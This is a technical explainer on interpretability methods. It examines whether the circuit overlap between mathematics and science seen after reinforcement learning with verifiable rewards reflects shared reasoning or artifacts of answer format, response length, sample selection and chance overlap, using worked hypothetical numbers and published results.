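# Separating shared reasoning circuits from shared formatting and response-length changes after reinforcement learning

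## What reinforcement learning changes, and what it means for two domains to share a circuit

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a stage of training in which a language model answers problems and earns a reward when a program confirms its answer. Developers apply it mostly to mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, but it often improves performance in other subjects too. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, only on 5,000 mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose from 40.6% to 66.3% on MATH500, a mathematics test, and from 10.7% to 19.6% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

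Suppose that a researcher identifies which internal parts of the model matter for mathematics and which matter for science, before and after the training, and finds that the two sets look more alike afterwards. (This half of the case is hypothetical, because Yang and colleagues did not look inside the model.) The mathematics training may have strengthened a reasoning mechanism that science questions also use. Alternatively, the model may have learnt to lay out all its answers in the same way, and this shared layout could be why the sets look more alike.

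The scores give some reason to take the formatting explanation seriously. GPQA offers four options per question, so blind guessing gets about 25%, and the model scored below that both before and after training. A model that does worse than guessing is probably losing marks for something besides its science, and an obvious candidate is that the scoring program can't read some of its answers. This is a guess, and Yang and colleagues instead attribute the gain to science material in the model's earlier training. They also found that training on knights-and-knaves puzzles, where the solver works out who is lying, raised the MATH500 score by 24.2 points, almost as much as the 25.7 points from training on mathematics. Training changed something general, but the scores alone don't show whether it was reasoning or presentation. However, *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) sorted the MATH500 errors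 of a different set of models and traced most of the gain to fewer reasoning errors, with badly formatted answers rare from the start.

### What the training rewards

In one step of RLVR, the model receives a problem and samples a group of responses, eight in the runs of Yang and colleagues. A program extracts the final answer from each response and compares it with the known solution, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights so that responses with above-average rewards become more probable and the rest less probable. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most common algorithm, scales each response's contribution to the update by its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight responses are correct, this factor is +1.73 for each correct response and −0.58 for each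 incorrect one.

Refinements aside, that one number applies to every token of the response (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Suppose four of the eight responses reached the right answer, but two of those four put it in the middle of a sentence, where the program doesn't check. The update makes the answer format that the program can read more probable, along with the arithmetic that came before it. It also makes the correct arithmetic in the other two responses less probable, because the program can't distinguish a formatting failure from an arithmetic error.

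Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) instead trains the model to reproduce example responses token by token. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) write both methods as one formula, with the update as an average over tokens of a weight times the gradient of that token's log-probability. Plain SFT gives every token the same weight and uses text from another source, while RLVR derives the weight from the reward and uses text the model generated. SFT can therefore teach the model a layout it has never used, but RLVR mostly increases the frequency of layouts it already produces occasionally.

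Some developers also reward formatting directly. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of automatically checked training tasks, gave a reward of 1.0 for the right answer and another 0.2 for the right format in its cross-domain runs. Rewards jumped early on because the models learned the format first.

Several habits can spread to every domain in this way. Responses can get longer or shorter. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a first phase of training in which they get shorter and a later one in which they grow. The model may also wrap its working in a pair of thinking tags, break it into numbered or spaced steps, and use a LaTeX command to draw a box around the answer. It may pick up stock phrases such as "let me check" or "wait". The tags, step breaks and box are format tokens, and the tokens that carry the problem's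 own reasoning are content tokens. Stock phrases are hard to classify because "let me check" is sometimes only a habit of phrasing and sometimes the start of a real check.

The starting point of a training run also matters. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, found that reinforcement learning alone produced unstructured responses in mixed languages, and Hu and colleagues report that a round of SFT beforehand fixed this. Many later models are trained the same way. The base model, meaning the model a run starts from, may therefore have a fixed layout before reinforcement learning begins, and comparing it with the trained model won't show what the SFT changed.

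### How researchers find a circuit

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Attention heads copy information from one token's position to another. MLP blocks (also called feed-forward blocks), each made of thousands of neurons, transform the information at a single position. Every head and block reads from the stream and adds its output back in, so any component can influence any later one. This makes the model a graph, with components as nodes and their connections as edges. A circuit is a subset of that graph that is causally important for some task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) covers models with between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks, and far more connections.

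Activation patching is the direct way to test whether part of a model matters. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) illustrates it with grammar. A model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and "The key on the cabinet" with "is". The researcher runs the model on the first phrase but replaces the activation of one component or connection with its activation from the run on the second. If the preference for "are" drops, that part was carrying relevant information. This takes many runs, because each part needs its own and even GPT-2 small, a tiny model by present standards, has 32,491 connections.

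Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned into a method for finding circuits, replaces all those runs with an estimate from calculus. In the simplest version, a component sends its output O to a later point in the network whose total input is H. Cutting the connection changes that input from H to H − O. If L is the loss, a number that goes up as the model does worse, then to first order

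L(H − O) − L(H) ≈ −⟨∇L, O⟩

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss at the receiving point and the angle brackets stand for the inner product. The right-hand side is the connection's attribution score. With an output of (2, −1) and a gradient of (−0.3, 0.1), the inner product is −0.7 and the score is +0.7, so cutting the connection should raise the loss by about 0.7. A single forward pass gives every output and a single backward pass gives every gradient, which means that all the connections get their scores together.

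Syed and colleagues measured the change from a corrupted input, like the "key" sentence above, instead of from zero. This works for templated sentences, but *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that a matching corrupted prompt is much harder to build for behaviour that runs over many steps. A worked mathematics solution is behaviour of this kind. Zhang and colleagues, who studied models before and after reinforcement learning, measured from zero. Their loss was the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the opening stretch of the model's own response. Every token in that stretch counts equally, whether it is a step break or a digit, so their scores reflect whatever produces the layout as well as whatever produces the mathematics.

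The estimate is also rough. On one small test case, Syed and colleagues found that attribution scores only weakly matched true patching effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. One reason is that a gradient can be flat at the clean input even when a larger change would matter. Hanna and colleagues therefore developed EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over five points between the corrupted and clean inputs. Its circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as those from plain EAP.

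After scoring, the researcher keeps the components with the largest scores, usually ignoring the sign, and calls them the circuit. The researcher chooses how many to keep; Li and Subramani tried cut-offs from the top 1% to the top 30%.

Attention heads and neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so some researchers study features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands. Each direction is a feature, ideally active on one recognisable kind of input. A crosscoder learns a common set of features for two models, such as a base model and its RL-trained version, so researchers can see which features both models have and which belong to only one.

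### How much overlap to expect by chance

The usual measure of circuit overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no components in common.

Two circuits picked at random will usually share some heads. Suppose a model has 100 heads and we draw two random sets of 20. Each head in the first set has a 20% chance of being in the second, so the sets share about 4 heads on average. With 4 shared heads, the two sets contain 36 different heads, and the index is 4/36, or about 0.11. Any measured index should be compared with this chance overlap. Hanna and colleagues test for significance with the hypergeometric distribution, the formula for draws without replacement. In this example, random sets have a probability of just under 2% of sharing at least 8 heads, which corresponds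 to an index of at least 0.25.

Chance overlap depends heavily on circuit size. Two random sets of 50 heads drawn from the same 100 share 25 on average, which gives an index of about 0.33. To limit this effect, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) chooses a circuit size at which about one shared head is expected by chance. Observed overlap also depends on the cut-off. When *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared circuits for symbolic arithmetic, code and word problems, the index peaked at roughly 50 to 100 neurons per layer, then fell as more neurons were included. An index measured at only one cut-off is therefore weak evidence about whether two domains share a circuit.

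A worse problem with the random baseline is that it treats every component as equally likely to be picked, when some are picked more often than others. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) found every MLP block of its models in the circuit for every task it tested. Circuits for unrelated tasks therefore routinely overlap more than the hypergeometric baseline predicts.

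### Three things "the same circuit" can mean

When someone reports that mathematics and science share a circuit, the claim could be about selection, about need or about computation.

**Selection** means that the scoring method picked many of the same components for both domains. The Jaccard index measures this and nothing more.

**Need** means that both domains depend on the same components, which researchers test by intervention. They can remove one domain's circuit and measure how far accuracy falls in the other. Removing any large piece of a network does damage, so Li and Subramani compare the fall with that from removing a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and blocks. Researchers can also keep one task's circuit intact, corrupt everything else, and measure how much of the model's performance on the other task survives. Hanna and colleagues call this cross-task faithfulness,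 and they found that moderate overlap predicts it poorly. Their circuits for naming a category ("diamonds, and other" leads to "gems") and for naming a capital's country had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit recovered 0.61 of the performance on capitals, but the capitals circuit recovered only 0.2 on categories. The category circuit was much larger, which probably explains much of the gap. Low overlap can also mislead, because a handful of shared connections may do much of the computation for several tasks, as Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) warn in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*

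**Computation** means that the shared components do the same job in both domains. Most people mean this by a common reasoning mechanism, and it takes the most work to show. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that two language tasks shared about 78% of their circuits' attention heads. Its case for reuse rests on interventions indicating that the heads followed largely the same process in both tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits for one copying task on more common and rarer words. The heads that appeared in every circuit were disproportionately those already known to do copying, and few of them had no part in it.

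Surface form doesn't always determine whether two tasks appear to share a circuit. Kisako and colleagues found similar circuits for the same sums in numerals and in number words, and rather different ones when the model only had to spell a sum out instead of solving it. But they designed their prompts to separate wording from task, and the outputs of an RL-trained model don't separate the two. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) had this problem on a small scale. Its two tasks both ended in a yes or a no, and the paper acknowledges that its comparison can't separate shared weighing of evidence from shared handling of the answer.

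An answer box poses the same difficulty on a larger scale. A head that only opens the box at the end of a solution would score highly on both mathematics and science. Removing it would lower performance under strict grading in both domains, and it would perform the same computation in each. The head would therefore meet the tests of selection, need and computation without being evidence of shared reasoning.

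## How a common format or longer responses can make circuits look shared

A head that opens the answer box in every domain may already have been in both the mathematics and science circuits before reinforcement learning, so its presence alone doesn't explain why overlap would rise afterward. To raise overlap, training would have to give such heads more weight in the measurement or change the measurement in some other way.

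### Mixing format tokens with content tokens

Take a response in which a fraction w of the tokens are format tokens. If the loss L is an average over all tokens, it splits into two parts,

L = w L_F + (1 − w) L_C

where L_F is the average loss on the format tokens and L_C the average loss on the content tokens. An attribution score multiplies a component's output by the gradient of L, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. The score s of every component therefore splits in the same way:

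s = w s_F + (1 − w) s_C

Here s_F is the score the component would get if only format tokens counted, and s_C is its score if only content tokens counted. The formula applies to Zhang and colleagues' scores because they averaged their loss over tokens. It also holds for EAP-IG, which uses the averaged gradients introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), because that method satisfies the linearity axiom. Exact activation patching has the same problem, because the change in an average loss is the same weighted average of the changes in its parts.

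A hypothetical example shows how this can affect the Jaccard index. A model has 100 heads, and a circuit consists of the 20 with the highest scores. Ten heads handle layout in both mathematics and science. Each domain also has 16 heads of its own that score zero in the other domain, and the remaining 58 heads score zero in both. No head contributes to the reasoning in both domains.

| Heads | Format part | Content part | Score at w = 10% | Score at w = 30% |
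|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 main layout heads | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 minor layout heads | 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 10 main heads of the domain | 0 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 6 minor heads of the domain | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Before training, format tokens make up 10% of each response. Each circuit contains the domain's own 16 heads and the 4 main layout heads, so the index is 4/36, or 0.11, about the chance level. After training, format tokens make up 30%. The minor layout heads now rank above the domain's minor heads, so each circuit contains 10 of the domain's own heads and 10 layout heads, and the index is 10/30, or 0.33. The index has tripled, although no head's format part or content part has changed and the domains still have no reasoning head in common. Random sets of this size share 10 or more heads only about once in 1,500 draws, so the overlap would still be highly significant in a hypergeometric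 test.

The size of the jump is also a poor measure of how much the format changed. The heads swap places when w passes 20%, so a rise from 19% to 21% would be enough to triple the index, and a further rise from 30% to 60% would not change it.

The formula holds for signed scores, but researchers usually rank components by absolute value. A head with a format part of +2 and a content part of −1 scores zero when a third of the tokens are format tokens, so it drops out of the circuit even though it matters for both kinds of token.

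A token's contribution to the score also depends on how confidently the model predicts it. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) is p − 1. The gradient is −0.5 when p is 0.5, but only −0.01 when p is 0.99. Once training has made an opening tag nearly certain, the tag therefore contributes almost nothing to a plain EAP score. In Zhang and colleagues' Mistral model before reinforcement learning, the average absolute score on MATH problems was about 700 times smaller when they scored only the first 3% of an average response's length than when they scored the first 10%. This may be because the responses begin with a stock opening that the model predicts with near certainty, though this is a guess. EAP-IG should be less affected, because it averages over intermediate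 points where the tag may not be certain yet.

The scores also depend on the comparison input. Syed and colleagues used corrupted inputs. If a corrupted input has the same layout as the clean one, a head that only handles layout should produce nearly the same output on both and score close to zero. *Beyond Patching* therefore requires the corrupted input to keep the clean input's surface form, length and tokenization. Scores measured from zero don't cancel out layout effects in this way, so token mixing should distort them more.

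If token mixing explains a rise in overlap, format tokens should contribute a large part of the scores of heads that newly appear in both circuits. Most of the rise should disappear when researchers compute the scores from content tokens alone. Some may remain, because the model predicts each content token partly from what it computed at earlier format tokens, and the gradient runs back through those positions. Overlap should also rise in domains where accuracy did not improve, as long as the responses adopted the common layout.

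### What longer responses do to the estimate

Responses can grow for reasons largely unrelated to the difficulty of the problem. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter model and found that its responses kept getting longer even on simple questions it answered perfectly on its first attempt. Under one version of the format rule, length rose rapidly while the reward stayed flat, because the model added garbled text after its answer and never stopped properly.

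Longer responses can raise the measured overlap between circuits by reducing noise. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that, for individual inputs to GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact patching effect was often about half its mean. With EAP estimates, it often exceeded the mean. Small fluctuations then determine which edges are included in the circuit. When they resampled the data for the same task and model and repeated the search, the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of only 0.56 with one another. Two domains with identical circuits would be unlikely to score higher.

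Méloux and colleagues used short templated prompts, so they did not test response length, but its effect is easy to sketch. Suppose a researcher averages scores over n responses of T tokens each. Some of the variance comes from differences between problems (call it a) and some from differences between the tokens of one response (call it b). If the tokens were independent, the variance of the average would be

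a/n + b/(nT)

Longer responses shrink only the second term, and by less than the formula suggests, because neighbouring tokens are correlated. Some evidence suggests that the token term is large. When Zhang and colleagues examined the DeepSeek-Math model as it was before reinforcement learning, the average absolute score on MATH fell by a factor of 4.1 when they scored the first 50% of an average response's length instead of the first 3%. Pure independent noise would also give a factor of about 4.1, the square root of 50/3. The match is probably partly luck, since the factor was 5.3 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and opening tokens differ from later ones in other ways.

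Suppose (again with invented numbers) that two circuits of 20 heads truly share 10, so the true overlap index is 0.33. If noisy scores identify each true member with a probability of 70% and fill the remaining places at random, the measured index will be about 0.19. If longer responses raise that probability to 90%, the measured index will rise to about 0.27, even though the circuits are the same.

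Noise reduction moves the index towards its true value, so it would lower the index for circuits with no heads in common. But the heads it reveals may handle layout rather than reasoning. If noise reduction explains the rise in the index, two circuits computed from separate halves of the mathematics problems should also agree more after training. Adding more problems for the model with short responses should produce a similar rise without reinforcement learning.

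Longer responses also contain different text. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on long worked solutions. Its average response on MATH500 grew from 684 to 3,972 tokens, and words such as "wait" and "alternatively" went from practically none to about 42 per response, or one every 95 tokens. This was SFT, but long responses from reinforcement learning contain similar phrases. This connective text looks much the same in every domain, so it acts like extra format tokens in the mixing formula. It can also grow without better reasoning. When Li and colleagues deleted two-thirds of the reasoning steps from the training solutions, fine-tuning still made the model write nine times as many tokens, but lowered its average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 56.7% to 53.5%.

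Tags and answer boxes have the opposite effect, because a response needs only one set of them. If they take up 20 tokens, they make up 10% of a 200-token response but 1% of a 2,000-token one. Training that lengthens responses therefore reduces the share of tags and boxes while adding connective text and step breaks. Determining whether w rises or falls overall requires counting tokens in the actual responses.

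Longer responses also put the answer later. A researcher who scores only a fixed-length opening section may catch the answer before training and miss it afterwards. Even when the whole response is scored, the answer's position can dominate the measurement. Garcia (2026) found this in a behavioural test reported in *The Last Word Often Wins*. Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model, worked solutions to 300 grade-school problems, with errors inserted into the last third of each solution. Accuracy fell by 76 points when the solutions ended with an explicit answer line, but by only 4 points when Garcia removed that line and kept the reasoning, so a test meant to identify the important reasoning steps had mostly picked out the answer line.

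The effect shrank towards zero in a 32-billion-parameter model, and Garcia did not study circuits. But the effect arises when a model reads a finished solution, and researchers who score a model's own response also run the finished text back through the model. If a response states its result and then repeats it in a box, the model can predict the boxed number by copying it from the line above. The copying heads would then score highly in both mathematics and science, however the model first computed the number.

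Training does not lengthen responses in every domain. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, a 2025 paper that covers six domains, found that responses to logic problems became steadily shorter when the model trained on logic alone. Responses to questions about tables stayed short even when it trained on all six domains together. If longer responses raise overlap, overlap should rise most between domains whose responses grew, and little or not at all where they stayed short. Comparing responses of equal length is another test, but the results are harder to interpret because training itself affects length.

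### Which answers enter the comparison

Researchers often compute circuits only from questions the model answers correctly, since a wrong answer may not involve the computation they want to study. Strict grading counts a correct answer as wrong if the scoring program can't read it, so training that improves the model's formatting can change which questions enter the comparison.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model can solve 30 calculation questions and 30 recall questions from a science test, both before and after training. Before training, it answers most recall questions with a clear option letter, and the program can read 24 of them. It tends to give the results of calculations within a sentence, and the program can read only 6. After training, all 60 answers are readable, so calculation questions rise from 20% of the science sample to 50%. Scores are averages over questions,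 so the mixing formula applies again, with the share of calculation questions in place of w. The science circuit moves towards the mathematics circuit because the science sample now contains more mathematics. The sample has also doubled, which reduces the noise.

In this case, the overlap between calculation in science and in mathematics may be real, but it would be wrong to think that reinforcement learning created it.

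Selecting responses by grade can also hide a change in format. If only some of the model's responses use the trained format before training, strict grading selects only those. The circuit from before training then already contains many layout heads, so if training spreads the format to the other responses, that change won't show up as a rise in overlap.

Zhang and colleagues used only questions that both models in a pair answered correctly, so the list of questions was the same for both. This removes the problem in the example, but the sample leaves out every question the earlier model got wrong. If selection explains a rise in overlap, the rise should disappear when the list is held constant. Grading the earlier model leniently should also bring its sample closer to the later model's.

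### When different formats hide a shared mechanism

Differences in format can also reduce overlap. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) computed a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that test subject-verb agreement, drawn from several sentence templates. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges between groups, even though a person would consider all the prompts one task. Circuits also depended on the template in two other language tasks and in a second small model.

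Other evidence suggests a weaker effect. When Méloux and colleagues paraphrased their prompts, the resulting circuits had an average index of 0.80, compared with 0.56 from resampling. However, they did not paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts, on which Wu and colleagues found the sharpest split.

Before reinforcement learning, a model may answer science questions with a single letter and mathematics problems with a worked solution. Circuit overlap between the two domains could then be low because the formats differ, even if the model uses a common reasoning mechanism for both. In that case, training that gives both domains the same format will raise the measured overlap, although the shared reasoning existed before training. Showing that format caused the rise therefore does not rule out shared reasoning. To check for this, a researcher can ask the earlier model to answer both kinds of question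 in the later format. If overlap is already high, training did not create it.

Wu and colleagues also give a reason to include unrelated tasks in the comparison. They studied models trained to have many zero weights, hoping that this would force different templates of one coding task into a single circuit. Overlap between templates increased as the weights became sparser. But overlap between different tasks rose by a comparable amount, so the increase may just mean that each component was used for more tasks. A rise in overlap between mathematics and science after reinforcement learning could have the same explanation unless overlap with some unrelated task stays flat.

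### When structure is part of the reasoning

Deciding when a step is finished and what to do next is arguably a large part of solving a problem, so the argument so far may be wrong to treat format as separate from reasoning. A head that raises the probability of a step break might do so because a sub-calculation is complete. If that is the reason in both mathematics and science, the head could reasonably be called a shared reasoning head.

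Further experiments by Li and colleagues support this objection. They took 4,618 correct long solutions to mathematics problems, altered them in different ways, and fine-tuned the same starting model on each version. The model averaged 56.7% on the four tests before fine-tuning and 66.3% after training on the unaltered solutions. Changing the wording or content of individual steps often did little harm. Accuracy was 63.1% after training on solutions that reached wrong answers, and 63.0% when every sentence containing a word like "wait" was removed from the solutions. Changing the order of steps did much more harm. Shuffling all the steps lowered accuracy to 56.1%, slightly below where it was before fine-tuning, and replacing them with steps from other problems lowered it to 44.5%. The model trained on shuffled steps still wrote long responses with many phrases like "wait", but over 92% of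 its responses opened with such a phrase, when there was nothing yet to reconsider.

Small differences among these figures mean little, because one of the four tests has only 30 problems. The content of the solutions matters, since accuracy fell to 2.7% when every digit in them was random. But shuffling the steps lowered accuracy enough to suggest that their organisation matters too.

The objection doesn't apply to every kind of format token. Li and colleagues altered only the thinking part of the solutions and left the final write-up and the tags around both parts unchanged. Their finding that the logical order of steps matters is therefore no reason to count tags or an answer box as reasoning. Their results also count against treating stock phrases as reasoning, because removing them lowered accuracy only slightly. Since they measured accuracy after SFT, their results don't show whether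 the heads that predict step breaks also keep the steps in order.

Step breaks therefore can't be classed cleanly as either format or content tokens in the mixing formula. Counting them as format may remove part of the reasoning from a score based on content tokens alone, while counting them as content leaves some pure layout in the score. A researcher can compute the overlap both ways. If the results differ, the conclusion depends on what the heads do at the step breaks, which attribution scores can't determine.

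## How much circuits and weight changes overlap without any shared reasoning

Circuits for unrelated tasks overlap a great deal, regardless of reinforcement learning. Li and Subramani measured this overlap in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters: two versions of Gemma 2, two of Llama 3.2, and Qwen3-4B. They didn't study the effects of reinforcement learning, but their measurements give researchers a baseline for how much overlap to expect before attributing any of it to the training.

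Li and Subramani chose six tasks and used 1,000 examples of each to find the circuits and another 200 to test them. The models added two-digit numbers, evaluated logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", and worked out which of two people named in a sentence receives an object (a standard test called IOI). They also answered multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object described in the prompt and about science, with the science questions drawn from an easy and a hard set of exam questions called ARC.

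They scored components with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), which uses a modified gradient that treats attention patterns and some other quantities as constants. They kept the top 10% of components for each example and defined a task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of its examples.

### Unrelated tasks share most of their components

Under EAP-IG, the circuits of two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. For circuits of equal size, this means about 72% of each circuit is also in the other. Under RelP, the average was about 0.38. Two random sets, each with 10% of the components, would have an index of about 0.05.

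When Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task, the index averaged only 0.23. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found similar disagreement between EAP-IG and ACDC, an older method that tests connections by patching them one at a time. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an index between 0.28 and 0.60 across five models. The circuits aren't arbitrary, though. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the analytic choices behind the circuit for one task in one small model and found an instability score of 0.27, against 0.42 for random circuits of the same size.

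Li and Subramani also tested what happens to accuracy when they set a circuit's outputs to zero. Their control was a random set from outside the circuit, matched in size and component type. They defined the necessity of a circuit as

(accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

If a model scores 90% intact, 70% without the random control set and 20% without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is 0.56. The EAP-IG circuits also had an average necessity of 0.56. The average for RelP circuits was only 0.11, so removing the RelP circuits did little more damage than removing a random set.

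The control sets can't have matched the circuits exactly in every case. By the paper's counts, the EAP-IG circuit for addition in Llama-3.2-3B contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, which leaves none for a control set. Some EAP-IG circuits may have high necessity partly because they contain many MLP blocks.

To test whether each circuit was specific to its task, and not just necessary for it, Li and Subramani also removed the circuits of the other five tasks. For circuits found with EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. For RelP, the gap was 5.4 points. Replacing outputs with their averages instead of zeros gave similar gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points, respectively.

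The gap can be near zero even when the tasks use different computations. Removing a circuit that contains most of a model's MLP blocks will probably ruin its performance on almost any task, and accuracy that has already collapsed can't fall much further. If removing a mathematics circuit ruins a model's science answers, researchers should therefore check whether removing a circuit for an unrelated task, such as IOI, ruins them too.

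### What the shared components are

Most of the overlap comes from MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components that appeared in the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks were MLP blocks. Li and Subramani suggest that these blocks do work every task needs, such as storing knowledge and converting tokens into a useful internal form, but they didn't examine individual blocks.

In the Gemma models, high overlap is almost guaranteed by arithmetic. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, and an example's circuit can include 24 components. Under EAP-IG, nearly all of these are MLP blocks. Any two sets of 23 blocks drawn from 26 must share at least 20, which gives an index of at least 0.77 whatever the tasks are. The logical expressions and IOI had identical circuits in these models, though the tasks have little in common.

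The Llama models have many more heads, so their circuits can differ more. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit has 57 components and shares an average of 26 with each of the other circuits. Random sets drawn from all 700 components would share about 5. But the addition circuit contains every MLP block, so it must share all the MLP blocks in the other task's circuit, about 18 on average. Choosing heads at random would add about 2 more, which raises the expected overlap to about 20 and explains most of the difference between 5 and 26. The circuits still share about 8 heads, compared with the 2 expected by chance, so some of the overlap needs another explanation.

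Li and Subramani looked at the three heads that appeared in all six circuits. One directed most of its attention to the token that marks the start of the text, a common pattern that probably has little to do with any particular task. Another attended to the tokens that contained the problem's content, which were the digits in addition, the true and false values in the logical expressions and the names in IOI. The last split its attention, but in the multiple-choice tasks it attended to the answer labels more than about 90% of the model's heads did.

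That last head may be a small example of overlap from a common answer format. Under RelP, the circuits for the colour questions and the science questions had an index between 0.46 and 0.86, above the average of 0.38 for all pairs of tasks. Finding a colour in a short passage and answering a science exam question have little in common except the lettered options. The corrupted prompts for these tasks differed from the clean ones only in the order of the options, so the scores mainly reflect how the model finds the letter of the right answer rather than how it reasons about science.

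Addition was an exception to the general lack of task-specific circuits. In a separate test, Li and Subramani used smaller circuits, made only of components that appeared in every example. When they removed the components found in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Component-level methods can therefore find components specific to a task, at least when the task is as narrow as adding two numbers.

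### Individual neurons give a different answer

Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with individual MLP neurons, which number about 229,000 to 350,000 per model. The circuits of different tasks now barely overlapped, with an index of at most 0.19 for every pair except the two sets of science questions, which reached 0.35 to 0.56. Removing a task's own neurons lowered its accuracy more than removing another task's neurons did, by 29.4 points under EAP-IG and 26.8 points under RelP.

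A low neuron overlap between tasks such as addition and science questions is weak evidence that they use different mechanisms, because the neurons also differed between examples of the same task. In the median case, the task's circuit covered only 3.9% of the neurons in an example's circuit under EAP-IG and 4.5% under RelP. When the units were heads and blocks, the coverage was 88.6% under EAP-IG and 78.4% under RelP.

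Even a very low overlap index can be above chance. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit shares an average of about 25 neurons with the circuits for other tasks, while random sets of the same sizes would share about 9.

In Gemma 2 2B, features from a sparse autoencoder behaved much like neurons. Their circuits were about as specific, and the task circuit covered 17.3% of an example's features on average, compared with 9.4% for neurons. On IOI, removing the 256 features that most examples had in common left accuracy at 100%, while removing the most important features for each example made the correct name far less probable. Li and Subramani concluded that the common features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the right name vary from one example to the next.

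Suppose the index between mathematics and science circuits rises from 0.40 to 0.55 after reinforcement learning, with heads and MLP blocks as the units and EAP-IG as the method. The new value would be no higher than the average for the mostly unrelated tasks above. The rise might still be real, but the level alone is not evidence of shared reasoning. A researcher who counted neurons in the same two models might find almost no overlap before or after training. Li and Subramani's figures don't transfer exactly to reasoning models, because their tasks had short answers and none involved several written steps. The safest baseline is an unrelated task in the same model, measured with the same method, circuit size and kind of unit.

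### Where reinforcement learning changes the weights

Overlap can also be measured at the still finer level of individual weights. *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing* (2024) found circuits that each contained 5% of a model's parameters. Circuits for different datasets overlapped by 13% to 18%, compared with the 5% expected if the parameters were chosen at random.

Researchers can also measure which weights the training changed, without identifying a circuit. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were effectively unchanged, differing by no more than 0.00001. The changes were similarly sparse in almost every weight matrix in every layer, so they weren't concentrated in particular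 heads or blocks.

Mukherjee and colleagues then compared the changed weights in pairs of runs that started from the same model. For each run in a pair, they measured overlap as the share of its changed weights that the other run also changed. By chance, that share would equal the fraction of all weights that the other run changed.

Two runs that differed only in their random seed had overlaps of 60.5% and 60.6%, against 36.7% by chance. In another pair, one run used preferred and rejected responses, and the other used correct and incorrect responses to mathematics problems. Their overlaps were 26.7% and 67.1%, against 14.6% and 36.7% by chance. Both pairs used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one given response over another, rather than RLVR. A third pair differed in seed, data and algorithm, with one run using DPO and the other using PRIME, which samples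 fresh responses during training.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that some supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes as small a share of the weights as reinforcement learning does. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on selected samples that closely matched what it would write itself, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same. In a published model trained by repeated rounds of a similar procedure, the figure was 69.4%. In ordinary SFT, where the examples come from elsewhere, only 6% to 15% stayed the same. DPO on unfamiliar responses also changed most of the weights. Sparse changes therefore seem to depend mainly on whether the training text resembles the model's own output. They aren't a sign that the model has learnt to reason, or that reinforcement learning has adjusted a part of the network devoted to reasoning.

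Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, extended the comparison to on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own responses and a teacher model provides feedback on every token. They compared an RLVR run with a distillation run that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. Of the weights that RLVR changed, 51.8% also changed in distillation, compared with 17.0% expected by chance. Of the weights that distillation changed, 67.5% also changed in RLVR, compared with 22.1% expected by chance.

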